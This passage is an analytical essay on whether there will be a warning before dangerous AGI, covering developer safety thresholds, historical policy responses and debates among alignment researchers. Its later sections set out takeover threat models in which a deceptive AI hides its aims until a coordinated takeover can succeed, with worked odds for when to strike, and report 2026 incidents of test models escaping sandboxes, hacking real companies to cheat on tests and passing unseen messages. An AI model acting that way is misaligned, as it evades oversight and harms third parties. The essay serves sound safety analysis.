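Governments face a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI capabilities improve quickly, but evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do harm, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to those risks.

Signs of AGI stay open to dispute partly because a model's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. This problem is called the evaluation gap. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to find loopholes in the tests, so an evaluator may fail to detect a dangerous ability. Developers don't disclose everything they know about their systems, and few outsiders can afford to build comparable systems to check. More test results may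 not resolve a dispute if people have good reasons to distrust the tests.

This depends on whether AI changes faster than people can study it, not on whether it jumps. Even perfectly smooth progress can make a two-year study out of date before it is finished, while a large jump might not cause this problem if nothing changed for ten years afterwards. Bengio and his two lead writers had to publish an update between the first and second editions of their review because, as they explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, one report a year could not keep up.

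The evidence has improved, though. In February 2026 Bengio told Transformer that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year", and pointed to early signs of deception and cheating in leading models. But the review he led that month concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. People could therefore cite the same experts for alarm if they cared more about the trend, or for reassurance if they cared more about what systems could do at the time.

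The dilemma is less of a problem for some policies than for others. Several governments have begun to require safety tests, incident reports or protection for whistleblowers, all of which produce evidence. These measures do relatively little harm if AI turns out to be safe, so governments can adopt them without first settling the main dispute. A long halt to AI development would do far more harm in that case, so ambiguous evidence is a much bigger obstacle to it.

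### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

AI companies have tried something close to the alarm that Grace proposed. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, specified capability thresholds, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and stricter safeguards for models that reached them. Anthropic also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.

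In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called ASL-3, which protect against theft of the model and against its use for weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold for these safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out. *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that the company's policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. Anthropic had recognised that this step might soon be necessary when it launched its previous model, and had used the time to prepare. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers took similar precautions that year.

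This is the best evidence that people can act on an ambiguous sign. If a rule requires evidence of safety, uncertainty triggers the safeguards even while people still disagree about what the model can do. The same uncertainty would be a reason to do nothing if the rule required proof of danger. Gradual progress also helped, because it brought models close to the threshold before they clearly passed it.

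But the step did not create agreement that AI had become dangerous. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a commenter wondered how the company distinguished a model that had reached the level from one it was only treating as if it had. Even people who followed the policy closely could not say whether a model had reached the level that was meant to serve as the alarm.

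When Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy that February, it acknowledged that the plan to build consensus had largely failed. The thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". The company's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had come out before such studies finished. Because the company was itself uncertain, it had only a weak case to present to others.

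Smooth progress probably lengthens this period of doubt. Suppose evaluators can place a threshold only to within a factor of ten, and capability doubles every seven months, as in METR's trend. Crossing the doubtful range would then take about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), or nearly two years. A large enough jump would take models from clearly below the threshold to clearly above it at once. People would have less to argue about, but they would also lose those two years to take precautions and improve the tests.

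Anthropic had its own reasons to loosen the policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and many of its safety goals are now public targets rather than firm commitments. Anthropic blamed the ambiguity, the political climate, and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. A company in a race has an incentive to find a threshold unclear when crossing it would be expensive. But other developers' precautions show that they were uncertain too, and Anthropic introduced the costlier safeguards in 2025, when it could have cited the uncertainty as a reason not to.

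The threshold for AI that can speed up AI research has been just as hard to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. In April it clarified that the threshold meant doubling the pace of progress in AI's overall capabilities rather than the productivity of researchers, after readers noticed that the wording allowed both. Under the earlier wording, a laboratory where every researcher worked twice as fast could have been judged either above or below the threshold.

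## Why a recognised danger may still go unanswered

People might still do too little even if everyone agreed that AGI was close and dangerous. Christiano, the best-known advocate of gradual takeoff, replied to Yudkowsky in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that catastrophically risky AI could plausibly exist soon, and that a strong consensus about it would probably not form until such systems posed a meaningful existential risk each year. "There is not necessarily any 'fire alarm,'" he wrote. Even with a consensus, he thought the world might well respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he had been 50-50 on whether humanity would rise to a new problem with very large stakes, and COVID-19 had made him less confident that it would.

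In the same list, Christiano calls Yudkowsky's expectation of sharp capability gains probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He expects AI to get gradually better at improving itself, by doing research much as people do. So a person can reject discontinuous takeoff and still doubt that there will be an alarm or an adequate response.

His agreement is limited evidence, because it is one person's judgement and he gives each point only a few sentences. He also thinks the world will probably go from feeling a large impact from AI to being unrecognisable within years, and possibly months, so his pessimism is little evidence about a smooth rise that lasts thirty years.

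He also claims less than Yudkowsky does. If consensus forms once AI poses a meaningful annual risk, it may still form in time. Suppose the risk is then 5% a year and an adequate response takes five years. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe during those years is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, so people who heeded an alarm that late would usually survive.

### The law of continued failure

Yudkowsky expects a poor response because of a general rule he calls the law of continued failure. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* illustrates it with a country that uses a nine-digit number, stored as plain text, as the password for every bank account and credit application. He says such a country will not fix the problem after thieves reveal a hundred million of the numbers, because a country able to respond well would not have set up the system. He makes an exception for institutions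 that do most things right and fail at only one or two steps.

Yudkowsky thinks that putting off all work on AGI until some unspecified alarm is a failure on the scale of the passwords. He had seen a small version when MIRI was short of money. A year later, people who had planned to donate "next year" quite often still planned to donate next year.

Some institutions do improve after a shock. *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, gives the example of Apollo 1, whose crew died in a cabin fire during a rehearsal in January 1967. NASA's engineers identified the probable causes as a worn silver-plated wire near a leaking coolant line and a cabin full of pure oxygen and flammable material. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon did so. The supplement treats this recovery as an exception, because NASA was already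 close to having a working spacecraft.

This defence can explain any outcome. If an institution improves, the defence says it must have been mostly competent, and if it doesn't, the law holds. A fair test needs an institution that was plainly failing beforehand. Until 1938, American law let companies sell medicines without checking that they were safe, a failure about as basic as the passwords. In the autumn of 1937, more than a hundred people died after taking a drug that its maker had dissolved in a poisonous solvent. The following June, Congress passed a law requiring companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it.

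That is a real counterexample, but the bill had been stuck in Congress since 1933. The deaths gave legislators a reason to pass something that other people had already worked out. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes the same pattern in one person. Its author says ChatGPT's release changed her mind at once mostly because she had already spent years thinking about what various AI abilities would mean for civilisation. A shock can also lead people to carry out a plan that has little to do with it. The book's supplement points out that after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq, which some officials had already wanted to do.

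A better rule might be that shocks help people who have a good plan ready. This is consistent with Yudkowsky's advice to start early, but it makes the claim about how people will respond less certain than his law does. Gradual progress would give people more time to prepare such plans. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that warnings now look more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, and complains that almost nobody is working on how to respond to one.

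People also have to be able to learn from a failure. Aviation became very safe because investigators could find the cause of a crash. According to the supplement, AI developers can't do this, and when a model misbehaves they retrain it until the behaviour is rare, without finding out what went wrong inside it. Christiano is more hopeful about the science. He thinks researchers can learn a lot about alignment from experiments before the stakes become critical, but he worries that nothing will force them to, since companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment.

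### COVID-19 as a practice run

A warning shot is a visible harm or near miss that falls short of catastrophe. In October 2022 Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* that the world had just had a warning shot about biological risks and wasted it. In early 2021 he had urged people in the effective altruism movement to do all they could to improve government policy on these risks, as practice for AI. One obvious target was gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more lethal or more contagious. Nearly two years later, he thought the movement had achieved almost nothing.

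He argues that this was the easy case. A pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. The research, he says, had perhaps half a dozen enthusiasts behind it and was often publicly funded. By contrast, enormous economic forces push AI forward, and the case for expecting disaster from it is more abstract. Anyone who still hopes governments will act sensibly after an AI warning shot therefore has to explain why sensible advisers will have so much more influence in 2041 than they had in 2021.

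Several people who replied to Soares were unconvinced:

- One listed cases in which governments had acted strongly, including the Y2K computer bug, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn-Lugar programme, through which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons.
- Another, in Britain, had found during the pandemic that influencing policy was easy and that few people were trying.
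- A third said that campaigners outside effective altruism expect a significant reform to take six to ten years, with many failures on the way.

A defender of Soares answered that AGI is a harder problem than any of those governments have solved, so a response as good as the one to Y2K would not be enough.

COVID-19 is a poor test of what people do about a danger they agree on, because scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory. Those who thought it came from an animal market had no new reason to restrict virology. The cost of pandemics in general was beyond dispute, however, and here Soares has a better case than the one he chose. One of the replies recalls that about $30 billion for pandemic preparedness was part of President Biden's main spending plan and then dropped out of it. (Another commenter thought Congress had approved smaller sums.)

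The response to gain-of-function research may also have been slow rather than absent. According to the book's supplement, by August 2025 the United States seemed inclined to stop funding the research, though countries had done little to coordinate and the subject had become more partisan. A five-year delay is tolerable if the danger grows slowly, but in a fast takeoff it could take up all the time available to respond.

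### Racing with open eyes

Competition can prevent a response even when everyone recognises the danger. Suppose five companies are building AGI, and each one that carries on adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe. A catastrophe would do each company 100 units of harm, and carrying on earns it 5 units of profit. A company that stops alone gives up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2, so it carries on. If all five stopped, each would give up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 10, so they would all be better off. Each company knows this but still has a reason to continue.

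More generally, let *b* be what one actor's restraint is worth to each actor, *c* what it costs the one who holds back, and *N* the number of actors. There are three cases:

- If *b* > *c*, restraint pays even for someone who acts alone.
- If *b* < *c* < *Nb*, everyone gains if all hold back, but each does better by letting the others do it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a binding agreement can solve it.
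- If *c* > *Nb*, restraint isn't worth the cost even if everybody joins in.

The size of the steps in AI progress isn't part of these conditions, but it can matter indirectly because a visible rise in danger raises *b*. In the example, each company would stop out of self-interest once it was adding more than 5 points of risk. By then the five together would be running a risk of over 25%, so a gradual rise may end the race only when it has become extremely dangerous. Profits may rise too, and if *b* and *c* double together, the conditions hold just as before.

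Yudkowsky makes this last point in a passage quoted in the replies to Soares. He compares AI to a nuclear bomb that pours out gold, but sets the atmosphere on fire if somebody turns up the flow past a level that nobody can predict. Real nuclear bombs did not work that way. He also grants that controlling them was made a great deal easier by the scarcity of uranium, the difficulty of building centrifuges, and the few great powers' wish to keep other countries from getting the bomb. The supply of advanced chips may be narrow enough to allow similar control over AI, but developers can also make progress through better software, which is much harder to control.

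Governments are in much the same position as the companies, and they also have difficulty checking what rival states are doing. Christiano notes that a policy of not building powerful AI would need international coordination that has often failed even when the stakes were unambiguous and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Still, five companies or two governments can negotiate in a way that millions of people cannot, and gradual progress would give them more time to negotiate and to develop ways of monitoring one another. The extra time would help most if they began before the profits became too large to give up.

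### What counts as proof

People who stand to lose from a response can also dispute the evidence. The pseudonymous writer Gwern made this point after Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved alarmingly in 2023. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes Gwern's remark that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". By definition, nothing terrible has happened in a warning shot, so one person can see a warning where another sees a minor bug that has since been patched.

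The book's supplement predicts that commercial interest will decide which interpretation developers prefer. Its hypothetical example is a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon that kills a large part of the population. AI companies might respond that the real danger was always the wrong people having AI, and that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say that a smarter model would have detected the trick. Because developers have an incentive to play down worrying evidence "even in their own minds", the supplement predicts that experts will never agree on what any single observation means. "Never" is too strong, since experts with no stake in a company can also judge the evidence, but they often depend on the companies for access to it.

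People can come to doubt a danger they once recognised. This happened with climate change, even though the planet was still warming and the evidence was far better than it is for AGI. *A Closer Look at Climate Change Skepticism* reports polls in which the share of Americans who said global warming was happening fell from 71% in 2008 to 57% in 2010. In Britain, the share who thought the climate was changing fell from 91% in 2005 to 78% in 2010. Nicholas Pidgeon of Cardiff University, who ran the British survey, blamed fatigue with the issue, the financial crisis, and groups that had worked for years to draw attention to uncertainties in the science.

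Motivated dismissal is hard to tell from honest doubt because both produce the same arguments. One clue is whether people ask for more proof when acting on the conclusion would be burdensome. This isn't irrational in itself, since burdensome measures do need better evidence. It becomes suspicious when someone will bet billions on a forecast of what AI will soon be able to do but dismisses a forecast of its dangers as speculation, even though both rest on the same trend.

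### Ozone, climate and recombinant DNA

If gradual dangers reliably brought a response in time, history should show it. Carbon dioxide is a good case, because scientists have measured its steady rise at an observatory in Hawaii since 1958. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, also built up gradually, and they damage the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, was a new technique in the 1970s, and its dangers were then entirely hypothetical.

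| | Ozone layer | Climate change | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scientific paper or warning | 1974 | 1896 | 1973 |
| Broad scientific agreement | 1976 | about 1995 | none before the rules |
| First binding rules | 1977 in the US, 1987 worldwide | 1997, in force 2005 | 1976, for research with US federal funding |

Governments agreed on the Kyoto Protocol about two years after climate scientists announced that they could discern a human influence on the climate, but took eleven years after scientists agreed about ozone to reach the Montreal Protocol. The order reverses if we count from the first paper on each problem, which gives 13 years for ozone and 101 for the climate. That comparison is unfair because Svante Arrhenius, who wrote the 1896 climate paper, liked the idea of a warmer world and wasn't warning anyone about it.

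The treaties differed much more in their effects. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, reports that 183 nations had ratified the Montreal Protocol and that global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. Over 130 had ratified Kyoto, but many of them were missing their targets, China had no obligations under it, and the United States had rejected it. Greenhouse gas emissions were still growing quickly. So governments can agree that a danger is real, and even sign a treaty about it, without doing much to reduce it.

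Sunstein explains the difference by what each treaty was worth to the United States. The country would have gained from carrying out Montreal's terms even if no other country did, which is the case where *b* is greater than *c*. For Kyoto, influential analyses suggested that Americans would lose even if every other party complied. Politicians believed those figures, though Sunstein doesn't endorse them and thinks a better-designed climate treaty would be in the world's interest.

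Substitutes made it cheap to give up CFCs. American companies led the search for them, and the United States cut its CFC use with limited economic disruption, according to Resources' *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*. Official estimates suggested that the benefit of preventing fatal skin cancers would alone far exceed the cost. The saving was so large, according to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times*, that rich countries could in effect pay poorer ones not to start making the chemicals. With climate change, many of the likely victims are poor and cannot pay rich emitters to stop.

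CFC use also involved fewer actors. The United States alone accounted for nearly half of the world's CFC use in the mid-1970s, whereas greenhouse gases come from almost every farm, vehicle and power station.

Reiner Grundmann, who studies science and technology, thinks this account is too simple. In *Ozone Histories of Convenience* (2012), he says that calculations of cost and benefit were not decisive. Congress restricted non-essential uses of CFCs in 1977, before anyone had shown that ozone levels were falling, and the Reagan administration then resisted further rules for a long time. A coalition of scientists and officials eventually prevailed. American manufacturers, already regulated at home, wanted European competitors to face the same limits. Britain opposed a treaty, citing uncertain science, but other European governments outmanoeuvred it after the Greens had entered the German parliament.

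Both accounts can be partly right. Low costs alone don't create a treaty, but they make one much easier to keep. Grundmann also says that industry had exaggerated how hard the change would be, and that substitutes appeared quickly once companies needed them. People arguing over a danger may therefore not know what a response will cost until they have begun one. The same may be true when AI companies say they can't afford to slow down, though some warnings about cost turn out to be right.

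The ozone case also combined a gradual danger with a surprise. In 1985 scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica, which hardly anyone had expected. They had not settled its cause when governments signed the treaty two years later. It is therefore hard to say how much the surprise helped bring the treaty about, and it can't explain the American law of 1977.

Biologists took precautions over gene splicing before anyone had been hurt, without needing a surprise or proof of danger. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, and in February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on precautions. The following year, the American government issued rules for the research it funded. According to Grace, a few people were worried at first, and some scientists opposed them until the end.

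Restraint required little sacrifice here too. It delayed work at a small number of laboratories, most of which depended on public money, and they could continue many experiments by using sealed rooms and weakened bacteria. Almost no industry existed to object, since Genentech, the first major company built on the technique, opened only in 1976. The danger later proved smaller than some had feared and the government relaxed its rules, so early action on weak evidence had caused little disruption even though it was partly unnecessary.

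Three famous cases show that a smooth rise in danger doesn't determine whether people respond, though they can't prove a rule. Climate change is the most relevant case for the response claim. The danger grew gradually, and scientists measured it well and came to agree about it, but emissions kept rising for decades afterwards. People can still limit the damage, so the failure isn't complete. But if a similar delay occurred with AGI and the point of no return came during it, the response claim would be true even without a jump.

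AGI resembles both CFCs and carbon dioxide in some ways. As with CFCs, only a few companies lead the field. A catastrophe would also harm the rich and powerful people building AI, so if they accepted that the danger was real, they would have much more reason to hold back than big emitters of carbon dioxide do. But the expected profits are immense, and no safe substitute for AGI offers the same benefits. Alignment research is in effect the search for one. This strengthens the claim that we should act now, because a safe design would make it much easier for everyone else to respond later.

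### Getting used to it

Gradual change may also stop people from feeling that anything is wrong. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, looked for this effect in 2.18 billion Twitter posts written in the United States between 2014 and 2016. They counted how often people in each county mentioned the weather each week, and compared this with the local temperature and its history. People commented more when temperatures were unusual, but much less after about five years of the same temperatures. They seemed to judge what was normal by the weather of two to eight years earlier.

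Moore and colleagues conclude that people had stopped finding extreme temperatures remarkable without adapting to them. Posts that didn't mention the weather were still gloomier in extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of them.

A moving baseline can hide a large change. Suppose the temperature rises by 0.05 degrees a year, and people compare each year with the average of the period from two to eight years before. Every year will seem a quarter of a degree warmer than normal, even after eighty years, when the total rise is four degrees. Moore and colleagues did this calculation more carefully, using climate models and a high-emissions future. They found that 26% of years this century would seem cooler than expected when measured against the moving baseline.

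A shifting sense of what is normal hides only slow change. On METR's trend, the length of tasks that AI can complete grows nearly 400-fold in five years, which is fast enough for people to notice. They might still get used to the pace. According to the book's supplement, each slightly more competent attempt by an AI to escape its developers' control will already seem familiar by the time it happens.

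Extreme events don't necessarily change minds, either, although Moore and colleagues thought that storms, floods and wildfires might be harder to get used to than average temperatures. *Record-breaking heat days disproportionately influence heat perceptions*, which analyses 1,605 survey responses, finds that people who had experienced more record-hot days were more likely to say that the heat had been excessive, but not significantly more likely to believe in climate change.

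How a gradual change is presented can affect how serious people think it is. In a 2025 study in Nature Human Behaviour, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw whether its lake had frozen each year, in data with an equally strong trend. On average, the temperature group rated the impact of climate change on the town at 6.6 out of 10 and the lake group rated it at 7.5, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The effect appeared again in a replication with 440 people and in a test with real lake and temperature records.

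In a further experiment with 398 people, 73% of those who saw the lake data thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures, though neither graph contained one. People who thought they saw a shift also rated the impact higher, whichever graph they had seen. Gradual AI progress can therefore feel abrupt if people follow it through yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can yet do a particular job, instead of through a slowly rising score. People designing an alarm could use this effect even without a real jump in AI progress. But the participants were only rating the problems of an imaginary town, and they were not asked to give anything up.

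## Whether dangerous AI would give warnings without a jump

Embarrassment, disputed evidence and competition can all stop people from acting on signs of danger. But there may also be few signs, because a dangerous AI might behave well until it could get away with behaving badly. People would then see little to worry about, even if they were attentive and willing to act and AI had improved smoothly.

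Ajeya Cotra describes how training could produce such an AI in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022). As a starting point, she assumes that companies work hard to make their models behave safely in everyday situations but take only basic precautions against a takeover, though she doesn't claim that companies will be this careless. An AI that understands its situation would then deliberately appear safe for as long as people were in control. Everyday tests would give good results whether or not the AI was safe.

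### Many copies of one AI

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, predicted in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that the AIs in use at any one time will be very similar. Training an advanced AI costs far more than running it, so most organisations will use copies of an existing one, and the few that train their own will imitate a method that has already worked. He therefore expected that either nearly all of these AIs will have the aims their developers intended, or nearly none will.

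Hubinger thinks people are unlikely to get a warning about deceptive AIs, which pretend to share their developers' aims. A deceptive AI that isn't sure of its strength has a reason to gamble on acting early if it might lose its chance, either because another AI moves first or because its developers replace it with one that wants something else. But if all the AIs want the same thing, they can wait and act together when people can no longer recover. He says this could happen in a slow, continuous takeoff with many competing developers.

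Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of seizing control today and would have a 90% chance in a year, and that failing is no worse for it than being replaced. It does better to wait unless it thinks an AI with different aims is more than two-thirds likely to replace it within the year, because at two-thirds, waiting also gives it a 30% chance of success (0.9 × 1/3). If it thinks replacement is likelier than that, it acts now, and people have a 70% chance of seeing it fail. An AI that expects its replacement to share its aims has no reason to act early.

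Similarity between AIs also makes a revealing mistake less likely. Suppose each of a hundred AIs has a 3% chance of badly overrating itself and acting too soon. The chance that at least one does so is about 95% (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) if their errors are independent, but only 3% if they are all copies with exactly the same judgement.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed in the comments. He is one of the field's optimists. In an interview summarised in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, he gave a 90% chance that AI would be safe without additional intervention, largely because he expected gradual development and thought researchers would correct problems as they came up. He doubted that AIs built in the same way would all have the same aims, because companies adapt a model to different tasks with different data. Human beings are very similar to one another too, he pointed out,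 and they still often fail to cooperate. He listed five ways in which a warning could come:

- An AI too incompetent to count as having good or bad aims does something that makes clear that more capable AIs built the same way will deceive people.
- An AI with bad aims tries to deceive people, and they catch it.
- A competent AI that is about to be replaced tries a plan that it knows will probably fail.
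- A person demonstrates convincingly that an AI has bad aims.
- Another AI demonstrates it.

Shah thought that similarity between AIs made only the last of these less likely. Hubinger replied that AIs acting together are also less likely to bungle a deception, and that an AI whose replacement shares its aims has little reason to try a desperate plan.

### Mutineers and embezzlers

Shah thought Hubinger was in effect predicting a discontinuity, in which AIs as a group go from hardly being able to deceive anyone to carrying out a coordinated takeover. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, answered that Hubinger's argument didn't depend on one. He distinguished three abilities that could all improve gradually: taking over the world, deceiving people, and judging whether a takeover would succeed. If AIs become good at deception and at judging their chances before they are able to take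 over, they will wait until they are likely to win, so the first attempt will probably succeed.

Kokotajlo compared this to a mutiny. Sailors who want to seize a ship keep quiet until morale is low, the captain is unpopular, and enough of them know that the others are ready. The captain may see nothing wrong until the day he loses the ship, though no sailor has suddenly become stronger or more treacherous. (The mutineers have to create common knowledge among themselves, which is what Yudkowsky thinks the public will fail to do about AGI.)

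A mutiny involves a sudden change in behaviour without a sudden gain in ability. Measurements of what AI can do might therefore follow a smooth trend right up to a takeover, so a smooth trend would not be evidence against a coming takeover.

Shah replied that the same reasoning would imply that people never deceive anyone until they can take over the world, when in fact they lie and steal for much smaller gains, and everyone knows it. He expected AIs to do the same. One might, for instance, trick a chief executive into handing over all of a company's money. Kokotajlo objected that the executive would then try to get the money back and shut the AI down, so a patient AI wouldn't try it. An AI might still try it if it could first put itself out of reach, perhaps by running a copy in North Korea, or if it only wanted something it could get quickly. He expected lesser deceptions if many different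 AIs developed slowly, but thought that probably wouldn't happen.

Shah and Kokotajlo agreed about the most extreme case, that people may never see an AI try and fail to take over before one succeeds. Shah didn't think this mattered much for predicting the future. Kokotajlo thought it mattered because some people were counting on failed attempts, which would make later ones much easier to prevent. He said he might agree with Shah that a lack of warnings would *probably* be due to a discontinuity, and objected only to the idea that it had to be.

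A lack of warnings can be evidence of a jump even if a smooth rise might also bring no warnings. Suppose a jump and a smooth rise are equally likely, and that no warnings come in 90% of cases with a jump and 20% of cases without one. If no warnings come, the chance that there was a jump is 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. But someone who knew that progress would be smooth should still expect a 20% chance of no warnings.

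### What counts as a warning

Part of the disagreement was about what "warning shot" meant. At first, Kokotajlo used it for something that would make people take the danger seriously, such as an accident that killed someone or cost millions of dollars. He expected plenty of evidence of danger even without such events. For example, a well-known AI playing a boat-racing video game had already gone round in circles collecting power-ups instead of finishing the race. Shah cared more about whether an incident could bring experts to agree, which a discovery during training might do. Kokotajlo moved towards this definition because Shah talked to more AI experts than he did. Hubinger wanted to reserve the term for obvious harm from an AI in use, and compared the difference to that between studying reactor meltdowns in a laboratory and having Chernobyl as an example.

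Shah then gave probabilities for incidents of increasing severity, assuming that there would be no discontinuity:

| Severity | One of Shah's examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, with damage mostly to reputation and trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing its owner would disapprove | 95% |
| Moderate, comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
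| Major, and huge news | An AI blows up an "enemy building" and hides its plan from everyone, including its designers | 60% |
| A failed takeover of the world | An AI tries to arrange simultaneous coups in the major governments | 20% |

Each figure assumes that people still haven't solved the problem by the time AIs able to deliberately cause that much damage are doing a significant amount of work. His overall estimates for such incidents were somewhat lower, since people might solve the problem early or it might never have existed. He left out takeover attempts that other AIs stop, because by then people would have lost meaningful control anyway. He also said the 20% mostly reflected his reluctance to give an extreme number.

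Shah is an optimist who assumes smooth progress, but his figures still imply a 40% chance of no major incident and an 80% chance of no failed takeover. The sign claim is about undeniable signs, and a failed takeover is the incident that people would find hardest to deny, so his figures support the claim more than his general outlook suggests.

The two men still disagreed about what lesser incidents would achieve. Kokotajlo expected them to make institutions and AI projects moderately more cautious, and thought only something like a failed takeover would do much more. Shah expected a major increase in caution, unless people were already being very cautious. (OpenAI's pause in training in September 2026, after a model gained limited internet access, was at least the kind of response he had in mind.)

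In another discussion, Shah imagined an AI that serves customers and has learned to value tips far more than other income. It lets people trick it into giving them free food, because many of them feel guilty and leave a large tip. In his scenario, companies lose millions of dollars, and safety researchers use the case to explain a more general danger. Kokotajlo wondered whether companies would settle for a cheap fix, or decide that the AI had failed because it wasn't clever enough and build a cleverer one.

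He also worried that expecting warnings could itself be dangerous. He imagined a company, OpenSoft, about to release a very capable model that MIRI fears is already deceptive. OpenSoft answers that progress is smooth and there have been no warning shots, so any problem will be mild. Shah thought this scenario quite likely, and said he would probably make similar arguments himself because past increases in scale had not changed AI's general abilities that much.

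A clean record is good evidence against some dangers but not others. Suppose someone thinks an AI has a 60% chance of being safe, a 20% chance of being reckless, and a 20% chance of being patient, meaning that it will hide its dangerous aims until it can win. Tests would expose a reckless AI 90% of the time but would never expose a patient one. If the AI passes, the chance that it is safe rises to 73% and the chance that it is reckless falls to 2%, but the chance that it is patient rises to 24%.

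### Why warnings may now be likelier

Early writers on AI safety, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom, tended to assume that AI would go from seeming safe to taking over with little in between. The 2026 post *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the way developers now build AI makes this less likely.

Developers often retrain and replace their models. A model that expects to lose its aims before it is strong enough to take over might make a clumsy attempt while it can, perhaps by seizing a laboratory's computers. Hubinger thought similar AIs would not have this fear of replacement. According to the post, a model might instead wait if it were confident of giving its successors the same aims.

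AI's abilities are also very uneven. A model can be very good at writing software but bad at judging how people will react, and so overestimate its chances of success. Kokotajlo's argument assumes that the ability to judge those chances comes early. If it comes late, the first attempts will fail and people will probably see them. The post also suggests that progress may be slow or stall, which would leave more time for things to go wrong on a small scale, and points to early signs such as models that pretend to have the right aims in tests. It claims only that the probability of dramatic warnings is too high to ignore, not that they are likely.

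### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident that fits this picture rather well. Gold (2026) reports in *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers* that the company was testing how good some new models were at hacking, with their usual safety restrictions turned off. The models escaped from the closed test environment through a previously unknown security flaw and moved through OpenAI's systems until they reached the internet. They guessed that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, had the answer to the test, so they broke into its servers and took it. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and told the police before learning where it came from.

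On Shah's scale this was a moderate incident, because a person who did the same would have committed a crime. It supports his view that AIs will do harm for small gains before they can get away with it. These models were skilled enough to find a new security flaw, but they used it to cheat on a test and their victim noticed, which an AI carefully planning a mutiny would have avoided. However, Kokotajlo had made an exception for AIs with short-term goals, so the incident doesn't show how an AI with a long-term plan would behave.

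Other incidents took much longer to come to light. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests* reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April, and two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets, but an error had given them internet access. One model found signs that its target was real and reasoned that these must be part of the simulation. Anthropic saw no indication that its models were trying to cheat, according to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026).

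The programmer Simon Willison (2026) kept a list of similar cases on his blog. A model from Meta broke into another company because of a mistake in its test environment. At the British government's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts at two tests, though as far as the institute knows they did no harm. Google's models broke into three companies in May. Google knew by July but thought the incidents too harmless to announce, and confirmed them only in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked. Also in September, researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a library of shared software, in May. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenAI models behind 'unprecedented cybersecurity incident' teamed up to break out* adds that OpenAI's agents had left one another messages for months without anyone noticing.

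Minor and moderate incidents have happened, as Shah expected, and nothing on this list comes close to his major category. But some went unnoticed for months even though the AIs made no obvious effort to hide, and companies that knew about others did not always tell the public. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI's hacking abilities, suspects there have been more and expects models to get better at lying. Incidents like these also can't show how common patient AIs are, because a patient AI would not have caused any.

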